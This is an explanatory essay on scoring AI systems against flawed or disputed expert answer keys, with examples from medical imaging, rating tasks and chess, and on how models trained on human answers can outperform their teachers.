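An answer key can record more than one answer per item. It can show, for example, that four dermatologists suspected one disease and two suspected another, and a grader can take the split into account. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, did this for a program that names skin conditions from photographs, with 419 conditions to choose from. Several dermatologists had looked at each case, and each had listed the conditions they considered possible, usually in order of likelihood.

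Earlier work had reduced these lists to one entry with a points system. A condition got 1 point from each dermatologist who put it first, half a point for second place and a third of a point for third, and the condition with the most points became the key. Stutz and colleagues show a case with six dermatologists where this method leaves a possible cancer out of the key. If tied conditions share a rank, hemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) gets 3.5 points and melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) gets 3.33, so the key would list only hemangioma.

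Two models each listed three conditions for this case. Both lists included hemangioma, so both models would get full marks under the one-entry key, but only one model also listed melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues distinguish such AI models by replacing the single key with many possible ones. They build a statistical model of how dermatologists arrive at their lists. For each case, they use it to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions that could lie behind the lists. An AI model's score is its average over the draws. In the melanoma case, the most probable condition was hemangioma in some draws and melanoma in others. The AI model that listed both was right in every draw, while the one that left out melanoma was right in 70%. With a second statistical model, the figures were 99% and 52%.

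The leading condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases in the data set. A program's accuracy could differ by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws, which a single score would not show. Programs also typically scored higher with the single-entry key than on average across the draws. Stutz and colleagues then tried a stricter test, in which a program had to name the two or three most probable conditions and no others. Accuracy fell sharply, and the ranking of the four programs changed. A developer choosing between them might therefore have picked a different program with the usual key than with the stricter test.

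The same problem affects programs designed to guarantee a certain level of reliability. Such a program can list several conditions and adjust the length of the list so that it includes the right one a set share of the time. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023) describes a program for diagnosing skin conditions that was tuned to include the right one 72% of the time, with voted answers as the key. Measured against the individual experts' answers, it fell short of that target by 10% on average.

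The method of Stutz and colleagues needs a number for how much to trust the dermatologists, which is hard to estimate from the data, so the researchers report results over a range of trust levels. With unlimited trust, every draw is the same and the uncertainty disappears, however much the experts disagreed. Like Dawid and Skene, the researchers assume that the experts' answers are independent once the underlying probabilities are fixed. If every dermatologist mistakes a rare disease for a common one, the draws will cluster tightly around the wrong disease.

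Votes can also hide what the voters think, because different opinions can produce the same split. Suppose 60 of 100 people call an online comment toxic and 40 don't. The 60 may be sure that it is toxic and the 40 sure that it isn't, or all 100 may think that either answer is reasonable, and 60 happened to choose "toxic" because the form made them pick one.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that nobody can infer what raters considered reasonable from such forced choices unless the form includes instructions for when more than one answer fits. Adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions would be enough, but they propose letting raters tick every answer that could reasonably apply and keeping the resulting sets.

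They applied this to choosing an AI grader, a language model that judges other models' answers. Developers usually pick the grader that agrees most often with people's forced choices. But people and models may break ties differently. If people tend to answer "not toxic" when they are torn, and an equally uncertain model tends to answer "toxic", the two will seem to disagree even though they interpret the comment the same way.

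Guerdan and colleagues compared commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. On the task of spotting toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second from last when they used forced choices. When they used the sets of reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did about 30% worse. Mistral Small is the better model for this task only if the sets are the better standard, as the paper argues. The case for using the sets is strongest when different users want doubtful items handled differently. For example, a website that wants to remove anything possibly toxic can count every "either" as toxic, but only if raters were allowed to record their doubts.

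When a question has a true answer, the share of experts who choose an answer isn't necessarily the probability that it is correct. When one radiologist in three reports a nodule, the chance of a nodule may be much higher than one in three if she is the only one who noticed a real shadow. A system that reproduces the radiologists' split perfectly has learned to predict their answers, but it could still be wrong about whether there is a nodule.

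### When the system helps to write its own key

Whichever method the graders use, they also have to decide whose opinions to include. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI*, tested SignalRAY, a program that more than 2,300 clinics use to read X-rays of dogs and cats. Eleven specialist radiologists each reported on about half of 50 cases from a veterinary hospital, so a typical case had five or six human readers as well as the program.

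The answer key came from a vote among the observers, one of which was the program, SignalRAY. A finding counted as abnormal if at least half of them called it abnormal. Against this key, SignalRAY had an accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 91.0% for the best radiologist and 87.5% for the median radiologist. Ndiaye and colleagues concluded that the program did almost as well as the best specialist, although it found only 68.8% of the abnormalities in the key.

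In a published commentary with the same main title, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) called this "circular logic", because the program's own results helped set the key it was graded against. If six radiologists split three to three, the program's result breaks the tie, so it is always marked correct. The same happens with five radiologists when two report an abnormality and three don't. If the program also reports an abnormality, half of the six results are abnormal, which is enough for the key to record an abnormality. If it doesn't, the key records a normal finding.

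However, each radiologist's own vote also went into the key, so the radiologists had the same advantage on the cases they read. This circularity makes everyone's accuracy look higher than it should, but it didn't obviously favour the program over the radiologists.

Joslyn and colleagues also raised objections that bear more directly on the comparison. When a radiologist left out something that others had reported, the researchers assumed that she considered it normal, and they counted even trivial abnormalities as abnormal. A specialist who saw a harmless change and didn't mention it would therefore be counted as missing an abnormality, whereas the program always gave an explicit answer. The study sorted findings into easy and hard by how much the observers disagreed, again counting the program as an observer, so a finding could be classed as hard because the program had misread it. The study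 also didn't use surgery, tissue samples or the later course of illness to check whether the majority was right.

Ndiaye and colleagues anticipated the last point in their original paper. They defended the vote as a way to draw on many experts instead of one, admitted that it may sometimes be wrong, especially on ambiguous findings, and warned readers not to take the exact accuracy figures too seriously. This is a better response to the charge of overconfidence than to the charge of circularity, because they could have had many experts vote without giving the program a vote.

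A leave-one-out comparison removes the circularity. The researcher sets one expert aside, makes the key from the others, and grades both that expert and the program against it, then repeats this with each expert in turn. Neither the expert nor the program being graded helps make the key, although the remaining experts may still share an error. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) prepares for such a comparison with 318 cases that three dermatologists had each reviewed. The public data combined the dermatologists' diagnoses in one list without saying who had made which, so the researchers had to reconstruct the three opinions from the confidence ratings. They used the fact that each dermatologist had listed the most likely diagnosis first.

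## What a score against a flawed key does and does not show

An answer key will probably contain some errors however it is made, and usually nobody knows which entries are wrong. How well a system's score reflects its true accuracy depends mainly on whether the system makes the same mistakes as the key.

### When the system and the key err independently

Suppose every item is a yes-or-no question with a true answer. The system gives the true answer on a share a of the items, and the key gives it on a share k. If their errors are independent, the system is no more likely to be wrong on an item where the key is wrong than on any other. Both are then right on a share ak of the items, and both are wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − k). With only two possible answers, the system and the key also agree when both are wrong, so

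expected score = ak + (1 − a)(1 − k)

For a key that is right on 90% of the items, this gives:

| System's true accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |

The system in the second row is right more often than the key, yet it seems to be wrong on 14% of the items. The system is right and the key is wrong on 9.5% of the items, and the reverse is true on 4.5%. A grader who counted every mismatch as the system's mistake would be wrong in about two thirds of those cases.

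These scores are too low, but they put the systems in the right order, and a grader who knows k can correct them by solving for a:

a = (score − (1 − k)) / (2k − 1)

A score of 86% gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 95%. The accuracy of this result depends on the estimate of k, the share of items on which the key is right. If the grader put k at 92%, she would get about 93%, and if she put it at 88%, she would get about 97%.

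*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a related result for tests with any number of categories. A system that is always right has the highest expected score if the key's errors depend only on an item's true category and if, within each category, the key gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

Real keys don't meet the first condition, because their errors also depend on how hard each item is. For example, radiologists overlook faint nodules more often than obvious ones. A system that is also less accurate on the hard images, or that was trained on the same radiologists' answers, will tend to be wrong on the same items as the key.

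### When the system repeats the key's errors

If the key to 100 yes-or-no items is wrong on 10 of them, a system that answers every item correctly scores 90%. A second system, which has learned to answer as the key's experts do, repeats all 10 of their errors and makes 10 more of its own. It also scores 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

| | Perfect system | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| System and key both right | 90 | 80 |
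| Both wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Only the system right | 10 | 0 |
| Only the key right | 0 | 10 |
| Score against the key | 90% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |

A grader who has only the score can't tell whether a system has surpassed the experts or copied them. The ranking of systems is also unreliable. The system that copies the experts scores higher than the independent system that is right on 95% of items, whose expected score is 86%.

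The score still puts limits on the true accuracy. Each system in the table differs from the key on 10 items, and the key is wrong on 10. If these are the same 10 items, the system is always right. If the two sets don't overlap, the system is wrong on 20. A score of 90% against this key is therefore compatible with any true accuracy from 80% to 100%.

A higher score can lower the upper limit on a system's true accuracy. Suppose a system scores 97% against the same key. It differs from the key on 3 items, so it must repeat at least 7 of the key's 10 errors, and its true accuracy is between 87% and 93%. Any system that scores higher than the key's accuracy must repeat some of the key's errors.

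Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they usually evaluate a new test by comparing it with an older one that also makes mistakes. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) distinguishes a test's "apparent" performance, measured against the older test, from its true performance. Earlier work it reviews found that apparent accuracy is too low when the two tests err independently and can be too high when they share errors.

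*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses a constructed example to show how shared errors can make a test look better than it is. The older test detects half of the patients who have the disease and never gives a false alarm. The new test detects 80% of all patients with the disease. If the tests' errors are independent, then among 100 patients with the disease, the new test will detect 40 of the 50 whom the older test detected, which gives the correct detection rate of 80%. But if the tests tend to miss the same patients (with a correlation of 0.4), the new test will detect 48 of those 50 and 32 of the other 50. Researchers who rely on the older test know of only the first 50 patients, so they will report a detection rate of 96%.

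Obradović found signs of shared errors in real data on BinaxNOW, a rapid test for COVID-19. In the final results of the study behind its US authorisation, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive on PCR, a laboratory test. But PCR also misses some infections. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović estimates that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infected people. The figure is 23.9% if the rapid test caught none of the infections that PCR missed, and 20% if everyone who was positive on the rapid test alone was infected. If the two tests had erred independently, the rapid test would have missed 15.4% of infected people, which is below this range. So if the assumptions about PCR are right, the tests tended to miss the same people, as can happen when two tests use the same kind of sample.

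Statistical corrections that assume independent errors don't solve the problem. In simulations for *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly once the new test shared errors with the older test used as the reference. Comparing two new tests is sometimes safer. According to *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one shared many errors with the older test and the other shared none. For AI systems, this suggests that comparing two systems trained on the same experts' answers is more trustworthy than comparing one of them with a system that learned in some other way.

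### Scores on clear and disputed items

If graders have kept each expert's vote, they can separate the items the experts agreed on from those they split on. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the votes to predict how well another expert would score, treating each answer as the toss of a biased coin. If three of five experts chose the key's answer, a sixth has a 60% chance of choosing it too, so the expected score on such items is 60%.

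If six in ten experts support each entry in a 100-item key, an expert has less than a 2 in 100,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. If nine in ten support each entry, the chance is 99%. Someone guessing yes or no at random has an expected score of 50% in both cases, so the expert's expected lead is 40 points on the clearer items but only 10 on the disputed ones. A test made up mostly of disputed items can therefore make a novice look nearly as good as an expert.

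The model assumes that the key follows the majority, that an additional expert is as likely as the others to side with the majority, and that answers to different items are independent. It also uses the observed split as the true probability, although five votes give only a rough estimate of it. A sixth expert won't always agree with a unanimous five, so Elangovan and colleagues set the expected score on unanimous items at 97%.

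They tested the model on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. The key for each of the 500 test images was the majority vote of five radiologists. Three other radiologists had read the same images, so the researchers could compare the model's predictions with expert readings. They also tested several AI models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. The table gives accuracy for four of the nine findings.

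| Finding | Votes for the key | Images | Three radiologists (average) | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices (tubes, pacemakers and the like) | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Lung opacity | 5 of 5 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| | 3 of 5 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Enlarged heart | 5 of 5 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| | 3 of 5 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
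| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 5 of 5 | 307 | 96% | 87% | 85% |
| | 3 of 5 | 83 | 62% | 51% | 45% |

Across all nine findings, the three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy on images where the five who made the key were unanimous and 63% where those five split three to two, close to the model's predictions of 97% and 60%. The same three radiologists read both sets of images, so the drop doesn't mean they were worse doctors than the five who made the key.

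The results for support devices show most clearly what a single overall score can hide. Elangovan and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of a reader's positive answers that match the key with the share of the key's positives that the reader finds. On unanimous images, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 and both AI models had 0.76. On split images, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the models stayed at about 0.75. The models' slight lead on split images probably doesn't reflect greater skill, because a reader who can't spot a pacemaker that five radiologists all saw is unlikely to be better at spotting the doubtful ones.

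There is weaker evidence that the gap between people and AI models always narrows on split images. Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by an average of about 10 points of accuracy on unanimous images and 3 on split ones, but GPT-5.1 trailed them by about 12 points on both. GPT-5.1's gap narrowed in F1, but F1 is unstable when a finding is rare, and only about 6 of the 162 images with unanimous labels for an enlarged heart were positive.

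Split images can also lead to the wrong ranking of two AI models. They made Gemini 2.5 look better than its successor, Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 did better on the unanimous images.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement when even experts score poorly. The results for each group should include the number of images, the number of experts who voted and the share of positive cases. Gemini 3's results for edema show why the share of positive cases matters. On the 76 split images, it scored 75% and the radiologists scored 60%. But the key was positive for only about 36% of those images, so a program that always answered "no edema" would have scored about 64%.

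This kind of report is better at identifying a weak system than one that has surpassed the experts. A system better than the experts could show its advantage most on hard images, where the key is least reliable. If the majority was right on 60% of the split images, a system that was always right would score 60% on them, the same as a typical radiologist. Unanimous entries can be wrong too. Both mammogram readers cleared some women who had cancer, and a system that imitated the readers would repeat those errors.

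### Setting limits on accuracy without the true answers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a test of whether a system is more accurate than the average annotator. The test uses the annotators' agreement with one another to set an upper limit on their average accuracy, and the system's agreement with their combined key to set a lower limit on its own. If the system's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average annotator. The test doesn't require the true answers or an estimate of the key's accuracy.

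The upper limit follows from the fact that two annotators agree whenever both are right. Suppose each is right on a share h of the items. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share h², and if they tend to be right on the same items, the share is larger. Their agreement is therefore at least h², which means that

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs of annotators)

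This step assumes that when one annotator is right on an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right on it too. That is reasonable when some items are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. It can fail if the annotators have different specialties. Two annotators who are each right on 90% of items but never wrong on the same one will agree on 80%, and the formula will put their accuracy at no more than 89.4%.

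For the lower limit, Xu and colleagues compare the system with the combined key, which is usually a majority vote. The system agrees with the key when both are right and when both give the same wrong answer. It is accurate when both are right and when it alone is right. So if it corrects at least as many of the key's errors as it repeats,

system's accuracy ≥ its agreement with the combined key

The formal assumption is that, on the items the key gets wrong, the system gives the true answer at least as often as any particular wrong answer. For yes-or-no items, this means the system must be right on at least half of those items.

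Suppose pairs of annotators agree on 81% of items on average, and a system scores 93% against their combined key. The average annotator is right on at most 90% of items (√0.81), and the system is right on at least 93%. If the two assumptions behind these bounds hold, the system is more accurate than the average annotator.

The average agreement used in the limit that Xu and colleagues prove also includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. With five annotators, this raises the average from 81% to 84.8% and the limit from 90% to 92.1%, so the system still passes, but with three the limit is about 93.5% and the system fails.

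Leaving out those self-comparisons gives an approximation that approaches the proved limit as the number of annotators grows, but can be too low when there are few. For example, if one of two annotators is always right and the other is right on 80% of yes-or-no items, they agree on 80% of the items. The approximation then puts their average accuracy at no more than 89.4%, although it is actually 90%.

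Xu and colleagues applied the test to published results on two collections of English text. In one, annotators judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, or rated their sentiment on a five-step scale. In the other, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

| Task | Items | Annotators per item | Upper limit for average annotator (proved) | Upper limit (approximate) | Best system's score |
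|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two options | 1,821 | 3 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, five options | 2,210 | 3 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentence pairs, three options | 10,000 | 5 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The best systems passed on two of the three tasks, StructBERT on two-option sentiment and SemBERT on sentence pairs. Both are language models from 2020. The five-option result is inconclusive because the annotators' true average could be well below 66% and the system's accuracy could be well above 59.1%.

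Xu and colleagues also calculated how confident one can be that the results aren't due to the particular items in each test. Using the approximate limit, they got more than 99.9% for SemBERT but only 62% for StructBERT, which had a smaller margin and far fewer items. Both figures depend on the assumptions being true.

The second assumption is the more doubtful one for a system trained on people's answers. It requires the system to be right on at least 5 of the 10 questions the key gets wrong, and the imitator is right on none of them. From the imitator's score of 90%, the formula gives a minimum accuracy of 90%, but its true accuracy is 80%.

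The test can therefore pass a system that is worse than the annotators. Suppose a large group of annotators are right on 85% of items on average and agree with one another on 78%. Their upper limit is about 88.3%. If their combined key is right on 90% of items, the imitator scores 90% against it, which is above that limit, and passes even though it is right less often than they are.

In the version published in 2023, Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. But a random guesser has no tendency to repeat the annotators' errors, while a system that learned from people like them may have picked up their habits. The assumption can therefore be harder for such a system to satisfy.

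They also checked both assumptions on two simple tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 images, each with 20 to 40 objects, and named the most common color or shape. On the images where the workers' combined answer was wrong, programs trained for the color task were always right. For the shape task, the stronger program was right on 89.5% of such images and the weaker one on 57.9%. These results support the assumption for programs that learned to detect objects in computer-generated images and then counted them. Those programs had no chance to learn the workers' mistakes, so the results are weak evidence about language models trained on human labels.

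Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers where possible to check the assumptions. These are most useful for items where the key is wrong, since they can show whether the system corrects the key's errors or repeats them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more broadly that popular language benchmarks have serious flaws that affect comparisons between people and models.

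Even when both assumptions hold, passing shows only that a system is better than the average annotator. If five annotators have an average accuracy of 90%, the best of them could be right on 98% of items and outperform a system that is right on 93%. Their combined answer may also be better than the system's. If all five are right on 90% of yes-or-no items and err independently, a majority vote is right on 99.1%. A hospital that can get five such opinions on every scan would do better to use the vote than the system, even though the system is more accurate than any one of the five.

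## How a learner can become better than its teachers

Many AI systems learn from the same kind of people who write the answer keys, so it is natural to doubt that they could ever be better than those people. The people or models that supply the training answers are the teachers, and the system that trains on those answers is the learner. The argument against the learner has three premises:

1. Training rewards the learner only for giving the answers its teachers gave.
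2. The learner will therefore answer every question as its teachers would.
3. A learner that answers as its teachers would also makes their mistakes, so it can't be right more often than they are.

Premise 1 is true of pure imitation, although some systems train on results instead, such as whether they won a game. Premise 3 is nearly always true, but premise 2 fails. When teachers disagree, no single answer matches all of them, and the learner may settle on the most common answer. A learner may also be too simple to reproduce its teachers' mistakes, or may not train long enough to learn them. If no teacher answered a question, the learner has to rely on what it learned from answers to other questions.

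*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a learner can outperform every one of its teachers. It can average out their errors (skill denoising), follow whichever teacher knows the subject (skill selection), or combine facts that no single teacher knows (skill generalization).

### Averaging out errors

A majority vote can make a learner better than its teachers for the same reason it can make an answer key better than a single expert. If three teachers are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a learner that always gives the majority's answer is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). With 25 teachers like this, it is right about 98% of the time. But if the teachers all make the same mistakes, the learner is right 70% of the time, however many teachers there are.

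The gain is smaller when teachers share some of their errors. Suppose every teacher gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, and each is independently right on 87.5% of the rest. Each teacher is still right on 70% of all questions, but a majority vote of three is right on only 76.6%, and adding more teachers cannot raise that above 80%.

A language model can take this kind of vote without being told to. It gives each possible answer a probability, and if seven in ten teachers say yes to a question, a well-trained learner will put the probability of "yes" at about 70%. Its answer depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it says no about three times in ten. At a temperature close to 0, it nearly always gives the most probable answer, which is the majority's.

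Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this is enough to beat the teachers. Let R be the average reward that a teacher or learner earns on a test. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, R is simply accuracy. A learner transcends its k teachers when

R(learner) > max(R(teacher 1), …, R(teacher k))

This is a higher standard than in the test by Xu and colleagues, where a system only had to beat the average annotator.

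Zhang and colleagues assume that a randomly chosen teacher answers each training question and that the learner has unlimited data, so that it reproduces the mix of answers exactly. At a temperature of 1, its reward is then the average of its teachers' rewards:

R(learner) = (R(teacher 1) + … + R(teacher k)) / k

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so this learner never beats the best teacher, and the argument against learners is correct in this case. At a low enough temperature, the learner beats the best teacher if the most common answer scores higher than that teacher does. With the three teachers above, the learner is right 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 78.4% of the time near 0.

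Averaging can work even when every teacher is usually wrong. Abreu and colleagues invented a world of people and places, so that no model could know the facts in advance, and had simulated teachers write paragraphs about it. In one experiment, each of 100 teachers knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 teachers agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, the 80 would all have given the same wrong answer and outnumbered the 20 who were right.

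### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They trained models on games from the website Lichess, all by players rated no higher than a set limit. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

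At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Neither surpassed its teachers without a low temperature. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak players may play reasonable moves for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment, but if they blunder in different ways, the most common move is still a good one. Consistent with this, Stockfish estimated that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 improved the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

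The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too alike. In positions that came up often in the data, the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose. They write that a 1000-rated player may resemble "a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. The explanation is plausible, but there were only three data sets, and the players in them differed in skill as well as in the variety of their moves. A simulation gives more direct support. Five artificial teachers each used a different distorted version of the correct rule to sort data points into ten classes. The learner beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

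Zhang and colleagues also warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. If almost no player considers the best move in a position, a vote won't select it.

### Choosing the right teacher

A learner can also do better than its teachers if they know about different subjects and mostly keep to what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 40% of medical ones, and for a doctor it is the other way round. On a test with equal numbers of both, each of them scores 65%. If the specialist in each subject wrote 90% of the training answers about it, a learner that answers in the same proportions will score

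0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

If the lawyer and the doctor had each written half of the answers in both subjects, the learner would score 65%, the same as they do.

Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two teachers, a and b. For each question, let r be a teacher's expected reward and g the probability that a training answer to that question comes from that teacher. The learner can surpass both teachers only if, averaged over the test,

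(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

In other words, the teacher who is better on a question must be more likely to answer it. The earlier proof that a learner can't win at a temperature of 1 doesn't apply here, because it assumed that every teacher was equally likely to answer every question.

In the fictional world, this route worked even when each teacher knew as little as 1% of the facts. With enough teachers, almost all of the learner's answers were correct, and accuracy rose the more closely the teachers kept to their own subjects. This route can succeed where averaging fails, because a misconception shared by most people does little harm if specialists write most of the answers on that subject. But many medical data sets lack that advantage because the people who build them assign cases to whichever expert is available.

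### Combining what different teachers know

Suppose one teacher knows which town a composer was born in, and another knows which country the town is in. Neither can name the composer's country of birth, but a learner that has both facts might be able to. Abreu and colleagues tested a model with a billion parameters on questions like this. The training data included every individual fact and 80,000 two-step answers that some teacher could give alone, but none that needed facts from two teachers.

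The model could recall nearly all the single facts, yet it answered only 34% of the two-teacher questions correctly. Guessing based on which names often appeared together would have scored 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step (here, the town), it scored more than 60%, although Abreu and colleagues point out that it then only had to pick the right teacher twice. So a learner can combine its teachers' knowledge, but the evidence from this experiment is much weaker than the evidence for averaging or choosing. The framework Abreu and colleagues use also doesn't cover the discovery of skills that no teacher has.

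Sometimes even a perfect imitator would need to know more than its teacher, which is an exception to premise 3. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical system that learns to predict the journal of Tycho Brahe, the 16th-century astronomer. Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night without working out the laws of planetary motion. A system that had worked them out would predict his next entry better, so training would favour it. The example works because the position of Mars determined what Brahe wrote. But when a radiologist overlooks a nodule and reports a healthy lung, a system that predicts her report perfectly has to predict the oversight too. The argument also concerns only what is possible in principle. The same page notes that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's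 mechanics.

### Models of experts

Psychologists found learners that beat their teachers long before language models existed. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared simple formulas with skilled people. According to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, both used numbers such as grades and test scores to predict outcomes such as how professors would rate new PhDs, and the formulas did better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas and other mechanical methods had an average advantage of about 10% in studies of health and behaviour. Meehl's formulas were based on what had actually happened to people, so their success doesn't yet show a learner surpassing its teacher. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) distinguishes these formulas from ones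 based only on an expert's judgments, and reports that both kinds beat human judges.

The second kind comes from Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. In passages quoted on Alpha Theory's blog, Goldberg reports that these models were generally more valid than the psychologists, even when he built them from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

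A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let v be the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the true diagnoses, m the correlation between her formula and the true diagnoses, and c the correlation between her formula and her own ratings. If everything the formula leaves out is random noise, such as the effect of a bad morning, then

v = m × c

With v at 0.30 and c at 0.75, m is 0.40, so the formula is more accurate than she is. It gives the same profile the same rating every time, and she doesn't. This is the averaging route with only one teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a single expert who sometimes picks at random and otherwise answers correctly.

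The formula loses its advantage if it leaves out something valuable. A psychologist may notice that two scores mean something together that neither means alone, which a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg found some valid judgment of this kind in the ratings, but generally not enough to make the psychologists more accurate than their formulas. A formula also can't correct a consistent bias, so if a psychologist always gives one score too much weight, her formula will too.

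It is less clear how much the formulas learned from the experts. Dawes found that even formulas with random weights beat real judges, as long as every score counted in the right direction. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from applying any sensible rule consistently.

### Weak teachers and strong learners

Goldberg's formulas were simpler than their teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied the opposite case, in which the learner is more capable than its teacher. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems that know more than people do, and used a small language model in place of the people.

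They first trained the small model on true answers, then had it answer new questions, mistakes included. A much larger model from the GPT-4 family trained on those answers. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on true answers, which gave a ceiling for its performance. Their measure is the share of the gap that the learner recovers:

(learner's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

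If the teacher is right on 60% of questions, the ceiling is 90%, and the learner is right on 75%, the learner has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest learners | Rewarding the learner for confidence in its own answers |
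| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each a little larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the learner on the text of the replies, without the preferences |

The learners beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but usually by much less than they could have. The confidence reward had the largest effect. With the weakest teacher and the largest learner, it raised the median share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller learners, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

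The learners also copied some of their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues found that a learner often agreed with its teacher on more questions than the teacher got right, which is possible only if the learner repeated some wrong answers. When the learner was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it copied more of the teacher's mistakes. Larger learners copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

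These learners had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, an advantage that premise 1 rules out. The weak teacher mostly had to show them which task to do. Burns and colleagues point out that this may make the results too optimistic for systems that surpass people, since nobody will have written down the knowledge those systems need. Such systems will probably also be good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors.

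### Work since 2025

Theorists have since tried to explain why a learner doesn't copy all of its teacher's answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) says that earlier explanations all gave the learner an advantage over the teacher, such as greater capacity, tighter limits on how closely it could fit the answers, or an early end to training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small image-recognition network and found that, with plentiful data, it corrected its teacher's labels early in training but could get worse if training went on too long. This matches the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues saw.

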